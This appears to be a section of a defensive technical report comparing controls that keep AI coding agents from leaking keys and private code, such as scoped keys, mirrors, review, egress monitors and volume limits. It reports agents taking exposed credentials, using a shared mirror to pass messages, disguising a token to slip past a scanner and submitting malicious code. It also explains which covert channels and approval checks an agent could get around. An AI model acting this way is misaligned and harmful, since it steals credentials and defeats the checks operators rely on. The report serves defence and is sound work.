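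Some tools can keep real keys away from the agent so that it can't leak them. Docker's proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the real key to a request after it leaves the sandbox. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real value only on requests to hosts that the user names.

Giving an agent a placeholder instead of a small secret, such as a key, protects the secret better than any traffic limit, because even a slow covert channel can carry a 256-bit key in minutes. Placeholders can't protect private source code, because the agent has to read it.

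The agent can also still use the key for anything the key permits. If the user's machine runs a program that signs logins with SSH keys, Docker's sandbox forwards access to it, so the agent can request signatures without seeing the private key. Depending on the key, that might be enough to push code as the user. Hiding a key therefore works best when the key also has narrow permissions, such as write access to one repository, so that the agent can neither steal the key nor use it to post elsewhere.

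Giving an agent a narrow key doesn't stop it from finding another one, as OpenAI's agents did with exposed Hugging Face keys. But Mythos 5 needed hundreds of actions to get a PyPI account. These incidents are the closest thing to a test of narrow credentials, and they suggest that lacking credentials slows an agent down but doesn't reliably stop it.

Using placeholders for keys has moderate drawbacks. Claude Code's proxy has to decrypt traffic to replace a placeholder with the real key, and some kinds of upload to Amazon's cloud fail because the proxy can't recompute their signatures. If the user names no hosts for a key, the proxy will send the real key to every allowlisted host the agent contacts.

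### Separate mirrors and publication held for review

A registry mirror stops agents from publishing packages on the public registry, but many agents shared OpenAI's mirror, which let them use it as a message board. Isolating agents from each other on the mirror would close that storage channel. This would require separate caches, or at least a cache in which no agent can write entries or see what others have requested. If the mirror fetches packages on demand, some information could still get out through which packages it requests from the public registry and when. Serving only packages approved in advance would narrow this further, but developers would have to wait for new packages to be approved.

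There is no published test of an isolated mirror.

Holding packages and commits for review addresses the overt channels directly, because a person sees them before they leave. Claude Code users can require approval for every push, even when the sandbox lets other commands run without asking. Claude Code applies this rule by checking the text of a command before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running program, however the command was written. A misaligned agent would therefore have a better chance of getting around the approval prompt than around the sandbox.

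According to Anthropic, the agent in its cloud service pushes its branch to GitHub before the user reviews the changes. This is reasonable for a private repository, but on a public one, any sensitive data in the branch is already exposed when the review starts.

Review takes time, and Anthropic warned in its earlier documentation that repeated approval requests make users less attentive. A reviewer may also miss a small secret inside a large, plausible change. Human review can catch an agent, as when a maintainer refused malicious code from the UK institute's agent, but that code was an attack on the project, not data hidden in useful work.

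AI can do part of the reviewing, as in Codex's "auto-review" mode, where another model examines actions that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. But a push to a permitted repository might not need elevated permissions, in which case the reviewer might never examine it.

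### Content inspection and volume limits

Content inspection looks for data that shouldn't leave, such as a known key, so it can limit overt exfiltration even to a legitimate destination. But the check that Singh and Srinivasa tested missed secrets in a slightly different form, and OpenAI's long-running model deliberately disguised a token. Simple matching therefore helps against mistakes but is much less useful against an agent that notices the scanner.

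GitHub uses an allowlist for a narrower purpose, replacing links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)" in text from its automated workflows. This prevents data from being sent to those domains when someone clicks a link. It doesn't affect plain text posted on GitHub.

More ambitious systems try to destroy hidden data without first recognising it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that inspects and rewrites outgoing messages. Metere's company built the monitor, so the paper isn't an independent test of it.

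In Metere's threat model, the agent is already trying to leak a secret. The attacker knows about the monitor, controls what the agent sends and when, and has an accomplice who can observe the output, but hasn't taken over the machine running the monitor. These assumptions fit a misaligned agent fairly well, but the tests used fixed encoding programs rather than a live agent that could adapt after each failure.

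The study measured how much information about the secret still got through:

| Setting or channel | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Text, default settings | Average capacity reduction of 60.2 percent |
| Text, all protections enforced | No measurable capacity left in any tested channel |
| One image-based channel | Upper limit of 3 bits per image at the default setting |

The 60.2 percent average overstates how well the default works. Of the nine content channels with individual results, the monitor fully closed five and left four fully open. An attacker who knows the design would choose one of the four. The monitor still flagged every attempt on those four, so an operator who read the alerts could have responded.

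The result for full enforcement is impressive but applies only to the encoding methods that Metere tested. At 3 bits per image, 86 images could still carry a 256-bit key. Metere also points out that one bit can always leak, because the agent can choose whether to send a message. Stricter settings may rewrite or cancel legitimate messages, including long blocks of code, so they are poorly suited to pushes to a code host.

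Volume limits work on both overt and covert channels, but mainly against transfers much larger than a key. A tight limit may interrupt package downloads and large legitimate changes. Paxson and colleagues tested a volume limit on DNS lookups with good results, but nobody has published a similar test for an agent's pushes.

### OpenAI's redesign after July 2026

OpenAI is combining several of these limits in the computing clusters where it trains and tests models. Its August report describes the changes, some of them still in progress:

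- **Destinations.** The clusters may contact only approved destinations. High-risk or untrusted work gets no internet access, either directly or through another server. It may use only a cached internet service, and only where a particular workflow needs it.
- **Separate barriers.** Untrusted code runs in virtual machines behind two network controls, one at the sandbox and another at the cluster. OpenAI is also trying to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network rules.
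- **Shared services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing services that agents can still reach.
- **Detection.** Approved connections get checks for intrusion, exfiltration and unusual volume. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

The ban on indirect access responds to the main failure in July, when a server with internet access made requests on the agents' behalf. Having two separate network controls should also help, because the cluster's rules would still restrict an agent that breaks out of its sandbox.

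In May, agents used exposed keys to write files to Hugging Face through the earlier web cache. A cache that only returned stored pages would have prevented this, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the new cached service refuses every request that writes data.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Before this change, on 27 June, staff had traced a network scan to a test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have faced more pressure to stop it if the alert had counted as severe.

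OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the new controls regularly but hasn't published results. The controls are designed for research clusters, where OpenAI can forbid outside access for risky work. A customer's coding agent often has to deliver code to an outside host, so it would also need the narrower rules for repositories and keys.

### The three permitted hosts again

In the earlier example with three permitted hosts, the domain list couldn't separate a push to the operator's repository from a post of private code to a stranger's. The narrower limits differ in whether they can:

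| Limit | Push to the operator's repository | Post to a stranger's repository |
|---|---|---|
| Domain allowlist alone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read-only requests | Blocked | Blocked |
| Rule for one repository | Allowed | Blocked |
| Key for one repository | Allowed | Blocked unless the agent finds another key |
| Review before publication | Waits for approval | Waits, and the reviewer can refuse |
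| Per-program rule | Allowed | Allowed if the agent uses the same program |
| Check for known secrets | Allowed if it finds none | Allowed if it finds none |
| Volume limit | Allowed if small enough | Allowed if small enough |

A repository rule is the clearest way to separate a legitimate push from one that leaks private code. A narrowly scoped key works nearly as well and doesn't require the proxy to decrypt traffic. It makes sense to use both, because an agent that found someone else's key would still be subject to the repository rule. Checking for known secrets doesn't help, because the private code may contain no keys and the operator expects private code in the legitimate push too.

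The other two hosts need their own rules. An isolated mirror would let the agent install its package but not publish one. At the model provider, a proxy like the one Houlamy and colleagues built can forward requests to run the model and refuse requests to store files. The fourth action, sending code to an unlisted server, stays blocked under every limit in the table.

An agent could also take a secret from elsewhere on the machine and hide it in a legitimate-looking push to the operator's own public repository. This is harder to stop because the host, repository, key and program are all correct. Only content inspection or a careful reviewer could catch the secret before publication, and both would have to find it among code that the operator wanted the agent to send.
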